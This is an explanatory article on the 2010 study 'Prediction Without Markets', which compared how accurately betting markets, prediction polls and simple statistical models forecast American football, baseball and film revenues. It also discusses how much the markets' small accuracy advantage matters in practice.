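# "Prediction Without Markets" (2010): how much more accurate are prediction markets than polls and simple models?

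## Why markets were expected to forecast best, and the evidence before 2010

*Prediction Without Markets* (2010) examines how much accuracy prediction markets add to forecasting. Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves, Duncan Watts and David Pennock, all then at Yahoo! Research in New York, presented the paper that June at a conference on electronic commerce. A prediction market trades contracts whose payoff depends on a future event, so the price can serve as a forecast. By 2010 many studies had reported that such markets beat polls and experts. The four researchers mostly accepted this ranking and asked how large the markets' advantage was and whether it mattered in practice. They found that markets were the most accurate at forecasting American football, baseball and film revenues, but by small margins.

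In a blog post also titled *Prediction Without Markets*, Goel (2010) compared the usual emphasis on rank to Usain Bolt's fame. Hardly anyone outside sprinting has heard of Darvis Patton, who finished eighth in the 100 metres at the 2008 Olympics, 340 milliseconds behind Bolt. Goel thought this emphasis on rank was perhaps fair in sport but often a mistake in statistics.

### How a price becomes a forecast

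The day before the 2008 US presidential election, $0.92 bought a contract on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange that faculty at the University of Iowa run for research. The contract paid $1 if Barack Obama won and nothing otherwise. If Obama's chance of winning is p, the contract is worth p × $1 + (1 − p) × $0 on average, which is p dollars. A trader who put the chance at 95% would expect to gain three cents by buying at 92, and a trader who put it at 88% would expect to gain four cents by selling. Trades of this kind move the price until buyers and sellers balance, and Goel and colleagues read the result as a 92% market-estimated probability. (The reading assumes that traders are indifferent to risk and that fees and tied-up money cost them nothing. Neither is quite true, which turns out to matter.)

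The standard argument for expecting this number to beat one from a survey begins with incentives. Markets reward accuracy, so traders have a reason to gather information that a survey respondent wouldn't bother with. Markets also give more weight to confident people, because they stake more, and the overconfident lose money over time. A price can therefore reflect the knowledge of a handful of well-informed traders, or of a crowd in which each person knows only part of what matters.

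The last step is the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect any information a rival method could obtain. Suppose a panel of experts had a record of forecasting better than the market. As long as it kept doing so, a trader could profit by buying when the panel's probability was above the price and selling when it was below. These trades would move the price towards the panel's probability until the panel no longer had an advantage.

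If this argument holds, no known method should beat the market for long, but the market may be only slightly more accurate than the alternatives. Where a simple method already captures most of the available information, its forecasts will be nearly the same as an efficient market's.

### The Iowa record and the "crystal ball"

Much of the enthusiasm was based on elections. *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run* (Berg, Nelson and Rietz, 2008) compared Iowa prices with 964 national polls from the five presidential elections of 1988 to 2004. All three authors were directors of the Iowa markets. The contracts paid $1 times a candidate's share of the vote, so a price of 53 cents was a forecast of 53%. The paper matched each poll with the midnight price on the last day of its fieldwork, before traders could have seen the poll's result, and rescaled both to the two main parties.

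The market was closer than the polls to the final result 74% of the time. Its average error was 1.82 percentage points, against 3.37 for the polls. More than 100 days before the election, the market's error was 2.65 points and the polls' was 4.49. In the last five days, the errors were 1.11 and 1.62. Averaging the five most recent polls made little difference, as the market was still closer in 71% of the comparisons. The market did poorly in some periods. Between 65 and 32 days before the 1988 vote, for example, it was more accurate than only one of thirteen polls. The market achieved its overall accuracy even though its traders were not representative of the electorate. In 2000, three quarters of the active traders were men and a fifth lived in Iowa.

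Results like these fed a campaign to loosen American gambling law. In the op-ed *When Gambling Is Good*, Tetlock and Hahn (2007) asked readers to imagine a president who could better foresee the Medicare budget or the effect of a settlement in Iraq on oil prices, and wrote that "such crystal balls are within our grasp." They said that markets often predict better than experts, but gave no figure for how much better. They also promoted a plan to exempt small, non-profit research markets from the gambling rules, with stakes of perhaps $2,000 a person. More than 20 researchers had endorsed the plan, including the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow, Daniel Kahneman, Thomas Schelling and Vernon Smith. In 2008 Arrow and 21 co-signers argued for the promise of prediction markets in the journal *Science*, a statement that Goel and colleagues list among the calls for widespread use.

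### Why a raw poll is the wrong rival

An opinion poll measures how people would vote today, while a market price forecasts the vote on election day. The two differ predictably because early leads tend to shrink. In *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?*, Erikson and Wlezien (2008) accepted the Iowa researchers' arithmetic but rejected their comparison of market prices with unadjusted polls. They argued that if an incumbent leads 60–40 in May, the May price should be compared with the November result that has historically followed such a lead.

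To work that out they took nearly every national presidential poll since 1952. For each of the 200 days before an election they fitted a line

V = α + βP

where P is the incumbent party's poll share minus 50 and V is its final vote share minus 50. The slope β was below 0.4 at 200 days out and about 0.8 by the end. Ignoring α, a slope of 0.4 turns a 60% poll share into a forecast of 54%. The constant α was generally positive in the summer, because polls at that stage understate the incumbent party. Each forecast used data only from earlier elections, so there was no benefit of hindsight.

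The average errors, in percentage points of the two-party vote, came out as follows.

| Election | Iowa price | Latest raw poll | Latest poll, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 3.93 | 5.55 | 2.86 |
| 1992 | 5.68 | 7.06 | 4.21 |
| 1996 | 1.01 | 5.32 | 1.76 |
| 2000 | 0.84 | 3.08 | 1.16 |
| 2004 | 0.89 | 1.52 | 0.79 |
| All | 2.41 | 4.46 | 2.13 |

The Iowa vote-share market was two points more accurate than raw polls. It was about a quarter of a point less accurate than corrected daily polls, and 0.7 points less accurate than corrected polls averaged over a week. But the daily polls' advantage comes from 1988 and 1992, and five elections are a very small sample, even with many days of data from each. It seems safer to conclude that the market and corrected polls were about equally accurate than that the polls were better.

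The polls' advantage was much larger for contracts that paid $1 if a candidate won, like the Obama contract. Erikson and Wlezien turned their vote forecasts into probabilities of victory, and these were closer to the outcome than the market price on 87% of days across the four elections from 1992 to 2004. Traders had been too cautious. In 1996, for example, the corrected polls implied that Bill Clinton was nearly certain to be re-elected long before the price did.

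This is hard to reconcile with the efficient-market argument, since anyone could have run the same regressions and traded on them. Part of the explanation may be that traders had little to gain. Erikson and Wlezien put the profit from betting on corrected polls in the vote-share market at about 1.4%, and the Iowa market capped each account at $500, so a fully invested trader stood to make roughly $7. This explanation is less convincing for the winner contracts, where the return was 15%.

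Berg and colleagues had anticipated the complaint about raw polls and gave three reasons for using them. They wanted evidence that would apply in settings with no long record from which to build a correction, they saw no agreement among forecasters on which correction was best, and the public saw the raw figures. The first reason is strong for, say, a firm launching a new kind of product, but much weaker for presidential elections, where half a century of polls was available.

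Prices have a known bias too, and it was Rothschild (2009), in *Forecasting Elections*, who corrected both sides. The favourite-longshot bias keeps the prices of likely winners too low and those of unlikely winners too high. Take a trader who is 95% sure of a Democratic win 60 days before the vote. Fees take 1.5 cents on the dollar and the stake is locked up for two months, so the trader may bid only 85 cents. Rothschild undid this with a formula that earlier researchers had estimated from presidential betting between 1880 and 2004:

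probability = Φ(1.64 × Φ⁻¹(price))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula leaves a price of 50 cents unchanged and moves all other prices closer to 0 or 1. It turns 85 cents into about 95%, and would turn Obama's 92 cents into about 99%.

Rothschild applied the correction to prices from Intrade, a commercial exchange based in Ireland, for 74 state-level presidential and Senate races over the last 130 days of the 2008 campaign. Intrade's uncorrected prices were slightly less accurate on average than FiveThirtyEight, Nate Silver's poll-based forecasting site, but the corrected prices were more accurate, chiefly early in the campaign and in races whose outcome was still in doubt. In the Senate races, their edge over FiveThirtyEight was not statistically significant, and they did about as well as Rothschild's own corrected polls. The market's lead is not very secure, because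 the data come from a single election year in which the races tended to move together. It is also little evidence that Intrade was better at picking winners, since Intrade and FiveThirtyEight favoured different candidates in just 25 of 1,156 paired forecasts.

### Pennock's football comparisons

One way to avoid the problem with raw polls is to use a prediction poll, which asks people how likely an event is and combines their answers. Pennock had already helped compare prediction polls with markets twice, using professional football games from the 2003 season.

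Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, mainly wanted to know whether traders need to risk real money. They recorded the last price before noon on game day for 208 games at TradeSports, a real-money exchange, and at NewsFutures, where people traded play money and the richest players could bid for a few prizes. Economists tended to expect real-money markets to be more accurate. But play-money markets could have an advantage, because traders can get rich in play money only by forecasting well, whereas real-money traders may have inherited what they bet.

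The two exchanges were almost equally accurate, with root mean squared errors (RMSE, defined below; lower is better) of 0.467 for play money and 0.468 for real money. The researchers also entered both sets of prices in ProbabilityFootball, an online contest in which people gave each team's chance of winning and earned points under a rule that rewarded honest probabilities. After 14 weeks the exchanges stood 11th and 12th against 1,947 people. The average of all the contestants' forecasts, which is a prediction poll, ranked 39th with an RMSE of 0.476. Play money may do better on football than on other subjects, since fans follow the sport closely whether or not they have cash at stake. *Statistical tests of real‐money versus play‐money prediction markets* (Rosenbloom and Notz, 2006) found real-money markets significantly more accurate on events outside sport.

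A year later, Chen, Chu and colleagues (2005) focused on the prediction poll in *Information Markets vs. Opinion Pools*. They used 210 games, the same two exchanges and forecasts from 1,966 contestants, which they combined in several ways. A plain average did well. Giving more weight to people with better past scores did not improve it, and adding poor forecasters did no harm. The average squared error was 0.2114 for NewsFutures, 0.2118 for TradeSports and 0.2174 for the plain average. To test whether such gaps could be due to chance, they randomly shuffled the forecasts of two methods 10,000 times. In about four out of five shuffles, the gap was larger than the actual one between NewsFutures and the plain average.

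The 2004 study had run the same kind of test on a largely overlapping set of games and found NewsFutures more accurate, at 99% confidence. Chen and colleagues traced the conflicting results to missing forecasts. Many contestants skipped games, and the contest counted each skipped game as a forecast of 50%. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues had used the contest's own average, which included these 50% forecasts, while Chen and colleagues excluded them. Since this choice could create or remove a statistically significant lead, the lead can't have been large.

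### Four measures of accuracy

For a yes-or-no event, let Xᵢ be 1 if event i happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let pᵢ be the forecast probability. Over n events,

RMSE = √[ (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − Xᵢ)² ]

The Brier score is the RMSE without the square root, so the squared errors in the 2005 study are Brier scores. Lower is better for both. Someone who always forecasts 50% gets an RMSE of 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.25, whatever happens.

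The other two measures need the forecasts in groups. Goel and colleagues rounded each sports probability to the nearest 5%, giving a rounded forecast p̃ᵢ, and then computed bᵢ, the share of events in that group that actually happened. Calibration error is the typical gap between them:

Calibration error = √[ (1/n) Σ (p̃ᵢ − bᵢ)² ]

If five events all have forecasts near 40% and three of them happen, then p̃ is 0.4, b is 0.6, and the group is off by 0.2. Discrimination measures how far the groups differ from the overall average b, and here higher is better:

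Discrimination = √[ (1/n) Σ (bᵢ − b)² ]

"Prediction Without Markets" uses rain in New York to show why calibration is not enough. The city gets about 121 days of precipitation a year, so a forecaster who predicts a 33% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated. But that forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Its discrimination is zero because every day gets the same forecast.

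For rounded forecasts of yes-or-no events, a standard identity connects the measures:

Brier score = b(1 − b) + (calibration error)² − (discrimination)²

The term b(1 − b) depends only on how common the event is, so forecasters can't change it. For rain in New York it is 0.33 × 0.67, or about 0.22, which gives an RMSE of 0.47 to a forecaster who always predicts the 33% base rate. The two exchanges had almost the same RMSE on football in 2003, so an RMSE means little unless it is compared with that of a forecaster who knows nothing about the particular day or game.

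## What the 2010 study did and found

Goel and colleagues chose sport and films partly because they wanted to test predictions on many events. Presidential elections and product launches are rare, whereas the National Football League (NFL) plays more than 250 games a season. Betting on sport is also a large, mature business. Nevada gamblers bet more than $1.1 billion on football and more than $500 million on baseball in 2008, so these markets should reflect about as much information as any.

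### Six ways to forecast a football game

The first method was the Las Vegas betting market, where bookmakers quote a point spread, a forecast of the home team's score minus the away team's. Everson's *Teaching Regression using American Football Scores* gives the example of a game in which Dallas is a 7-point favourite over Philadelphia. A bet on Dallas pays only if Dallas wins by more than 7, and a bet on Philadelphia pays if Philadelphia wins or loses by less than 7. If Dallas wins by exactly 7, no money changes hands. Bookmakers move the spread during the week as bets come in. They typically keep 10% of the winnings, so if the two sides attract about the same amount of money, they profit whatever the score and don't need to forecast it. The spread is still about right on average. Over the 768 regular-season games of 2004 to 2006, home teams did an average of 0.3 points worse than the spread,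 which is well within sampling error.

The second market was TradeSports, the real-money exchange from the 2004 and 2005 studies.

Two of the other methods were prediction polls. Probability Sports was the free online contest that had supplied the forecasts for those earlier studies. Contestants could enter forecasts until noon on game day, and for each game they scored

100 − 400 × (probability given to the losing team)²

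A forecast of 50% scores zero whichever team wins. A forecast of 80% gains 84 points if it is right and loses 156 if it is wrong. Chen and colleagues point out that only the top few won prizes, which gave everyone a reason to submit forecasts somewhat more extreme than they believed. For each of 2,017 games from 2000 to 2007, Goel and colleagues took the plain average of the forecasts, which numbered about 700 per game and 1.4 million in total.

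The average of all the forecasts scored far better than the typical contestant. *An Empirical Comparison of Algorithms for Aggregating Expert Predictions* (Dani, Madani and colleagues, 2012) analysed the football contests of 2000 to 2004 and found that in every season the median contestant finished with a negative score. More than half of the entrants would have done better by answering 50% every time. The average earned about 3,000 points a season, and most of the more elaborate ways of combining forecasts that Dani and colleagues tested did no better. The most consistent exception gave less weight to contestants whose forecasts were far from the consensus, so the plain average may slightly understate what a poll of these people could achieve.

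The second poll was much cruder. In each of 15 weeks of the 2008 season, the researchers asked 100 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, how likely one team was to beat the other in each of the coming weekend's games. Respondents also said whether they were confident, and the researchers averaged only the confident answers. The pay was $0.03 a forecast, right or wrong, so respondents had no financial reason to answer carefully. The site also had no particular appeal to football experts.

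The last two methods were statistical models. The baseline model gives the home team a 58% chance in every game, because home teams won 58% of the time over 31 years. The win-loss model adds the two teams' recent records:

P(home win) = 0.58 + (R_A − R_B)/2

R_A is the home team's win rate over its last 16 games, and R_B is the visitors' win rate over theirs. Suppose the home team has won 12 of 16 (0.75) and the visitors 8 of 16 (0.50). The home team's record is 25 percentage points better than even, so it should win about 58% + 25% = 83% of its home games. The visitors have an even record, so they should lose about 58% of their away games. The model averages the two figures, which gives the home team a 70.5% chance of winning (0.58 + 0.25/2). If the same teams played at the visitors' ground, the weaker team would have a 45.5% chance of winning.

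The formula ignores injuries, weather and the strength of past opponents. It can even exceed 100%, giving an unbeaten home team a 108% chance against a winless visitor. Goel and colleagues got similar results when they fitted a logistic regression, which keeps probabilities between 0% and 100%, to the same records.

### Turning points into probabilities

The polls and models produced probabilities, while the football markets mostly produced point spreads. To put them on one scale, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to 7,152 games from 1978 to 2008:

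P(home win) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁ × spread))

The curve rises from near 0 for heavy underdogs to near 1 for heavy favourites, and the data determine its position and steepness. The paper omits the fitted values of β₀ and β₁, but other conversions from point spreads to win probabilities indicate the scale. Everson's data imply that a 7-point favourite wins about 70% of the time. A worked example in Pro-Football-Reference's *The P-F-R Win Probability Model*, which assumes that final margins follow a bell curve centred on the spread, gives 69%.

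The researchers could check the conversion directly for 494 games, because they also had money-line odds, which come from bets on who wins regardless of the margin. The two sets of probabilities had a correlation of 0.99.

They also used a straight-line regression to convert the polls' and models' probabilities into points. This probably helped the polls and models a little. If a poll's probabilities are all too close to 50%, the regression fits a steeper line, which corrects for this.

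### The football results

| Method | Calibration error | Discrimination | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas market | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| TradeSports | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| Probability Sports | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Win-loss model | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Mechanical Turk poll | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Baseline model | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.49 |

The markets were the most accurate, but they beat a model that ignores which teams are playing by only 0.03. When error is measured in points, both markets had an RMSE of 13.3. Probability Sports was 0.1 points worse, the win-loss model was 0.4 points worse, and the baseline model's RMSE was 14.5. The paper's two headline figures come from the smaller gaps. The market was 1% better than a poll of football enthusiasts (0.1 is about 1% of 13.3) and 3% better than a simple model (0.4 is about 3%).

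The betting line has similar errors in other data. The error is 13.2 points in Everson's 768 games, and Pro-Football-Reference uses 13.45 for the 1978 to 2012 seasons. In Everson's data, the spread accounts for only 17% of the variation in final margins, so even a very good market leaves most of the result unexplained.

The Mechanical Turk poll had the largest calibration error, and Goel and colleagues concluded that it was less well calibrated than the other methods, but the difference may be mostly an effect of sample size. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster shows some calibration error, because in a small group of games with 60% favourites, the favourites rarely win exactly 60% of the time. With k groups of forecasts and n games, the error expected from chance is roughly √(0.24 × k/n), where 0.24 is about the variance of a single result. Fifteen weeks of NFL football contain at most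 240 games, and if the poll's forecasts fell into ten groups, the formula gives 0.10. For 7,152 games and 15 groups it gives 0.02, and both figures match the table. The same noise inflates discrimination, so the poll's small lead over Las Vegas on that measure isn't good evidence that it was better at spotting likely winners. The two effects roughly cancel in the RMSE.

The gaps might also have been small because the betting market was forecasting poorly. To test this, the researchers tried to improve on the spread with a regression that forecast the final margin from the spread, whether the home team was the favourite, and a separate adjustment for each home team and each away team. If bettors habitually overrated Dallas, for example, the adjustment for Dallas would correct for it. The researchers divided the games into five parts and forecast each part with a regression fitted to the other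 four. The RMSE was 13.3 points, the same as for the spread alone. This rules out lasting biases about particular teams or home favourites. The regression would probably miss a bias that lasted only a season or two, because the team adjustments stay the same for the whole period.

The baseline model came so close partly because NFL rules, such as the salary cap, keep teams evenly matched, so a forecast near 50% is seldom far wrong. Goel and colleagues looked separately at games between a team that had won at least nine of its last 16 and a team that had lost at least nine, which made up 37% of the data. In those games, the baseline model's RMSE rose to 15.1 points. The win-loss model's was 13.5, still close to the markets, with TradeSports at 13.0 and Las Vegas at 13.2. Probability Sports had an RMSE of 13.4.

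This test is easier for the win-loss model than it might seem. A nine-win team's visit to a seven-win team counts as lopsided, but the model gives the home team a 52% chance of winning. Selecting games by win-loss record also favours a model built from those records. A harder test would use games between teams with similar records where one team had, for example, just lost its quarterback.

### Baseball

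Baseball was a harder test than football of the claim that simple methods come close to markets. A last-minute pass can decide a football game, so perhaps forecasters can know little in advance. Much more information is available about baseball, which has its own field of statistical analysis, sabermetrics, with a dedicated journal. Bettors can consider who is pitching and how well each batter has hit lately, but the win-loss model uses none of this. If such details matter much, the market's lead should have been larger in baseball than in football.

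The researchers compared the Las Vegas market with the two models on 19,633 Major League Baseball games from 1999 to 2006. The models had the same form as before, but used a home-win rate of 54% and each team's record over its last 162 games, the length of a regular season. The market and the win-loss model both had an RMSE of 0.49, and the baseline model had 0.50, about the same as always predicting a 50% chance of a home win. Calibration errors were 0.02 for the market and the win-loss model and 0.01 for the baseline model.

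In baseball, the market discriminated slightly better than the win-loss model, at 0.09 against 0.07. Their RMSEs tie at 0.49 partly because of rounding, as the identity that links the measures gives about 0.491 for the market and 0.494 for the model. Baseball offered more data than football, but its results were even harder to forecast, and both methods discriminated only about half as well.

### Films

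Sports leagues try to keep contests close, but no one does this for films, so the researchers turned to the Hollywood Stock Exchange, a play-money market in films that advocates of prediction markets often cited as a success. They forecast the opening-weekend revenue of 97 films released between September 2008 and September 2009. Because the exchange's prices reflect a film's first four weeks as well as its opening weekend, they used a regression to convert the price on the day before release into an opening-weekend forecast.

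The rival model used two facts about each film, the number of screens on which it opened and the number of Yahoo! searches for it in the week before:

log(revenue) = β₀ + β₁ × log(screens) + β₂ × log(searches)

A search counted towards a film if the film's Internet Movie Database page appeared on the first page of results. Goel and colleagues compared search counts to polling data, since both measure public interest. The number of screens presumably reflects some expert judgement too, as cinemas give more screens to films they expect to do well. The researchers left out budgets, genres, directors and actors for simplicity.

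Revenues ranged from hundreds of thousands of dollars to hundreds of millions, so a few blockbusters would have dominated errors measured in dollars. The researchers instead used the natural logarithm of revenue, which measures errors as ratios. A forecast of $10 million for a film that earns $20 million is then as wrong as a forecast of $100 million for one that earns $200 million. They tested the model by leave-one-out estimation, forecasting each of the 97 films with a model fitted to the other 96, so that no film's own revenue could influence its forecast.

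| Method | Calibration error | Discrimination | RMSE (log scale) | RMSE as a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollywood Stock Exchange | 0.34 | 1.81 | 0.65 | 1.9 |
| Screens and searches | 0.27 | 1.78 | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| Baseline model | 0.09 | 0.00 | 1.90 | 6.7 |

The last column is e raised to the RMSE. Goel and colleagues interpreted the RMSEs of 0.65 and 0.69 as errors of about 65% and 69%, but that approximation works only for small errors. Both the market and the model were typically off by closer to a factor of two in either direction. The market's RMSE was 6% lower than the model's. The baseline model, which forecast $8.1 million for every film, was typically off by a factor of nearly seven. Unlike in sport, much of the variation in outcomes could be predicted in advance, and two easily obtained numbers captured most of that predictable variation.

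The 6% figure may slightly overstate the market's advantage. The paper describes leave-one-out testing for the model but doesn't mention it for the regression that converted the exchange's prices. If the researchers fitted and tested that regression on the same 97 films, that would account for roughly two of the six percentage points.

### Unmatched games and missing standard errors

The football methods were tested on different games. The Las Vegas data run from 1978 to 2008, the Probability Sports data from 2000 to 2007, and the Mechanical Turk poll covers part of 2008. The paper gives neither dates nor a number of games for TradeSports. Some seasons are harder to forecast than others, and the betting line's error differs by 0.3 points between Everson's three seasons and Pro-Football-Reference's 35, three times the gap between the markets and Probability Sports. The matched comparison from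 2005 is somewhat reassuring because its results for TradeSports and the contest average correspond to RMSEs of 0.460 and 0.466, very close to the 2010 figures.

Newspapers printed the spread, so contestants could also look it up before they answered. The accuracy of Probability Sports therefore doesn't clearly show how well a poll would do without a betting market to consult, though the win-loss model doesn't have this problem.

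However, the researchers chose their models after the results were in, while bettors had to commit before each game. The researchers also estimated the 58% home-win rate from 31 years of games, including ones that the models then "forecast". This can't have helped much, because home teams won 56% of Everson's games, and using 58% instead changes the baseline model's Brier score by about 0.0003. The choice of which facts to include is harder to assess, because the paper doesn't say how many other simple models the researchers tried.

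Goel and colleagues report no standard errors or significance tests for the differences between methods. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, the standard error of an RMSE is about RMSE/√(2n). Over the full 31 seasons, the standard error is 0.1 points for both the Las Vegas market and the win-loss model, so the 0.4-point gap between them is very unlikely to be chance. The standard error for Probability Sports is 0.2 points, twice its distance from the markets, and for the Mechanical Turk poll it is about 0.6 points. For the films, it is about 0.05 on the log scale, compared with a gap of 0.04 between the exchange and the model. These standard errors overstate the uncertainty in the difference between two methods scored on the same events, because an upset increases both methods' errors. Calculating by how much would require the individual forecasts.

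## Is a 3% advantage small? The argument and the reactions

Even where a gap in the study is too large to be chance, Goel and colleagues doubted that it would matter much in practice. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A method can rank first and still be barely better than its rivals. In his blog post, Goel called the habit of overlooking this the "Gold Medal Syndrome".
2. In football, baseball and films, the markets beat simple methods by only a few per cent.
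3. Political, policy and business decisions come up fairly rarely, and a poor forecast is only one of the things that can go wrong with them.
4. A lead of a few per cent will therefore seldom improve these decisions enough to repay the cost of a market.

Their example was a firm deciding whether to develop a new product. If a market forecasts the product's share of sales slightly better than a poll would, it's hard to see why the firm would choose differently. They offered this as a suggestion and did not try to settle what counts as a substantive improvement. They complained that enthusiasm for markets had "outpaced the evidence", but wrote at the end of the paper that they "remain enthusiastic about prediction markets". Goel's post allowed that the markets' lead might be larger, or matter more, in other applications.

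They also pointed to older research on simple methods. Clemen's 1989 review found that simple ways of combining forecasts often work about as well as complex ones. Makridakis and colleagues compared forecasting models for economic and business data and found that the simplest performed almost the same as the most sophisticated. Neither body of work included markets, so this research supports the general finding about simple methods more than the specific claim about prediction markets.

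### How much of the market's gain a simple method achieves

A percentage of the RMSE is an awkward way to judge whether a gap between methods is small. Most of the 13.3-point error in football comes from events nobody could have foreseen before kick-off, such as a dropped pass. Every method shares that error, so including it in the denominator makes any gap look small.

An alternative is to measure how much the market improves on the baseline model, and then ask what share of this improvement a rival method also achieves. Goel and colleagues did not calculate this share, but their figures are enough to work it out:

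Share of the gain = (baseline RMSE² − rival RMSE²) / (baseline RMSE² − market RMSE²)

In football, the squared errors are 210.3 for the baseline model, 187.7 for the win-loss model and 176.9 for the market. Compared with the baseline, the win-loss model reduces the squared error by 22.6 and the market reduces it by 33.4, so the win-loss model achieves 68% of the market's improvement.

| Event and rival method | Rival's RMSE above the market's | Share of the gain |
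|---|---|---|
| Football, Probability Sports | 1% | 92% |
| Football, win-loss model | 3% | 68% |
| Baseball, win-loss model | under 1% | about 60% |
| Films, screens and searches | 6% | 98% |

The published RMSEs for baseball are rounded too coarsely to use, so the baseball row uses the identity that links the Brier score to calibration error and discrimination. As a check, the identity reproduces all six of the study's RMSEs for win probabilities to two decimal places, and it gives almost the same shares for football, 68% for the win-loss model and 93% for Probability Sports. Because of rounding, the 68% could be anything from about 60% to 74%, and the baseball figure could be below half or above three quarters.

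Ranking the rows by the gap in information almost reverses their order by percentage. The 3% advantage in football reflects a sizeable gap, since the betting market's improvement over the baseline model was about 1.5 times the win-loss model's. The 6% advantage in films reflects almost no gap. Goel and colleagues wrote in their abstract that two or three parameters captured nearly all the predictive power in these domains. That is true of films, but it seems too strong for football and baseball, where the methods performed similarly mainly because so little was predictable.

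### Is football a special case?

Watts described the first reactions in *Everything Is Obvious* (2011), a popular book about the limits of common sense. When the team told other prediction-market researchers about the football result, those researchers attributed it to the sport's evenly matched teams and the large role of luck in its games. They wanted to see the same result in a more predictable setting.

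In response, Watts first points to baseball, which has no meaningful salary cap. But as he also says, baseball results are even closer to random than football results, so baseball isn't the high-signal test the other researchers had asked for.

The book also understates how much the football forecasts differed. Watts puts the best and worst methods about 3 percentage points apart, which fits the RMSEs of 0.46 and 0.49 for win probabilities. This is a different 3% from the paper's headline figure, which compares the market with the win-loss model on points. Watts also writes that the average errors of the market and the win-loss model in forecasting the margin differed by less than a tenth of a point. In the paper, the difference is 0.4 points. The 0.1 gap is the figure for Probability Sports, so Watts may have mixed up the two.

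The paper's other reply was to look only at games between a winning team and a losing team. In these games, which make up 37% of the data, the win-loss model stayed close to the market, and its share of the Las Vegas market's gain rose to about 85%. Working backwards from the overall figures gives a share of roughly 40% in the other 63% of games, though rounding makes this figure very imprecise. A lower share there makes sense, because records contain most of what there is to know when one team's is much better, but when they are similar, bettors have to rely on other information that the model doesn't have.

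Films are the better answer to the objection, because there was plenty of signal for traders to find. But one of the model's two inputs, the screen count, already reflects the industry's own forecast, and distributors and cinemas lose money if that forecast is wrong. The study therefore compared a play-money exchange with the judgement of a real-money industry plus a measure of public interest, and the traders could presumably see the screen counts too. A government considering a new policy will rarely have such useful data for a regression.

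### Politics and policy

Goel and colleagues expected readers to object that politics differs from sport and films. They replied that Erikson and Wlezien's corrected polls had outperformed the Iowa market. They also cited a model by Graefe and Armstrong that forecast election winners from voters' views on a single issue. It picked winners better than the Iowa market did but forecast vote shares less accurately. Goel and colleagues added that in research on expert political predictions, statistical models had beaten individual experts and compared well with the experts' combined forecasts.

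This evidence shows that a market can be less accurate than a simple method in politics. It is weaker evidence of the usual size of the gap, because the election results come from a few contests and the research on experts did not test markets directly. It also mostly concerns elections, for which forecasters have decades of polls. Goel and colleagues conceded that traders in well-designed election markets would presumably learn from the rival methods in time, and that the markets might regain their lead.

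### When a small gap is worth paying for

"Prediction Without Markets" also concedes that small differences can add up for people who bet or trade often. Watts makes the same point about gamblers who bet on hundreds or thousands of games. If a bookmaker keeps 10% of winnings, a gambler must win about 53% of bets against the spread to break even, so one or two percentage points separate a profit from a loss. Data Colada, a blog by behavioural scientists, describes a statistical model by Cade Massey, a professor at the Wharton business school, and Rufus Peabody, a sports analyst, that outperforms Las Vegas on an identifiable subset of football games. A gambler would value that edge even if it barely changed the RMSE.

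For other decisions, a simple model of insurance shows when extra accuracy matters. Suppose an organisation can pay C to protect itself against an event that would cause a loss of L. It should pay whenever the probability of the event is greater than C/L. If protection costs $300,000 and the loss would be $1 million, the threshold is 30%. Forecasts of 40% and 44% are both above it, so they lead to the same choice and the more accurate one adds no value. Two forecasts lead to different choices only if the threshold falls between them.

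Suppose the organisation faces many such decisions, with thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let p be the forecast, and count the loss as 1. If the event doesn't happen, the organisation wastes C whenever the threshold is below p, which costs p²/2 on average. If the event does happen, it goes without protection whenever the threshold is above p, which costs (1 − p)²/2 on average. In both cases the waste is half the squared error, so the average waste over many decisions is half the Brier score.

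The football Brier scores are about 0.215 for the Las Vegas market and 0.224 for the win-loss model. With $1 million at stake each time, using the market instead of the model would save a little under $5,000 per decision. A firm that makes one such decision a year probably couldn't run a market for that, which supports Goel and colleagues. But with $1 billion at stake, the saving is nearly $5 million. Policy decisions may be rare, but some are very large, and the argument from rarity doesn't take this into account. (All of this assumes that the gap in policy would resemble the gap in football, which nobody knew in 2010.)

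Paul Hewitt, a chartered accountant in Toronto who blogged about prediction markets, drew a harsher conclusion from the study. In *Truth in Advertising*, a post on the blog Midas Oracle, he praised it as an honest paper in a field where many researchers had ties to companies that sold markets. He wanted to judge forecasts by the standard auditors use for errors, which they treat as material only if correcting them would change someone's decision. By that standard, a slightly better forecast has no benefit if it leaves the decision unchanged.

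This is right about any single decision once both forecasts are known. It is less helpful to a firm that hasn't yet set up a market, because the firm can't tell in advance when the forecasts will fall on opposite sides of the threshold. As the insurance example shows, a market can be worth a little on average even if it usually doesn't change the decision.

Hewitt's point about costs is harder to answer. A company's prediction market often relies on the company's existing forecasts, and at Hewlett-Packard some of the same people took part in both. The company therefore couldn't drop those forecasts and expect the market to stay as accurate, so the whole cost of the market comes on top of the cost of the forecasts. In another piece on Midas Oracle, Hewitt examined the eight Hewlett-Packard markets that could be compared with an official forecast. In one, the official forecast was off by 59.5%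 and the market by 53.3%, and Hewitt thought no manager would care about the difference.

In slides for a 2015 course at Duke University, Pennock answered the question of whether prediction markets work with a plain yes. His evidence included the Hewlett-Packard market beating the sales forecast in six cases out of eight, and the Iowa market beating polls in 451 cases out of 596. Both figures count wins, and *Prediction Without Markets* had criticised such evidence for leaving out the size of the lead. A lecture slide has little room for qualifications, though, and Pennock had not abandoned the paper's main demand. In *Designing Markets for Prediction*, published in the winter of 2010, Chen and Pennock cited the study when they wrote that designers must compare markets with polls, models and other methods that serve the same purpose.

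### Speed

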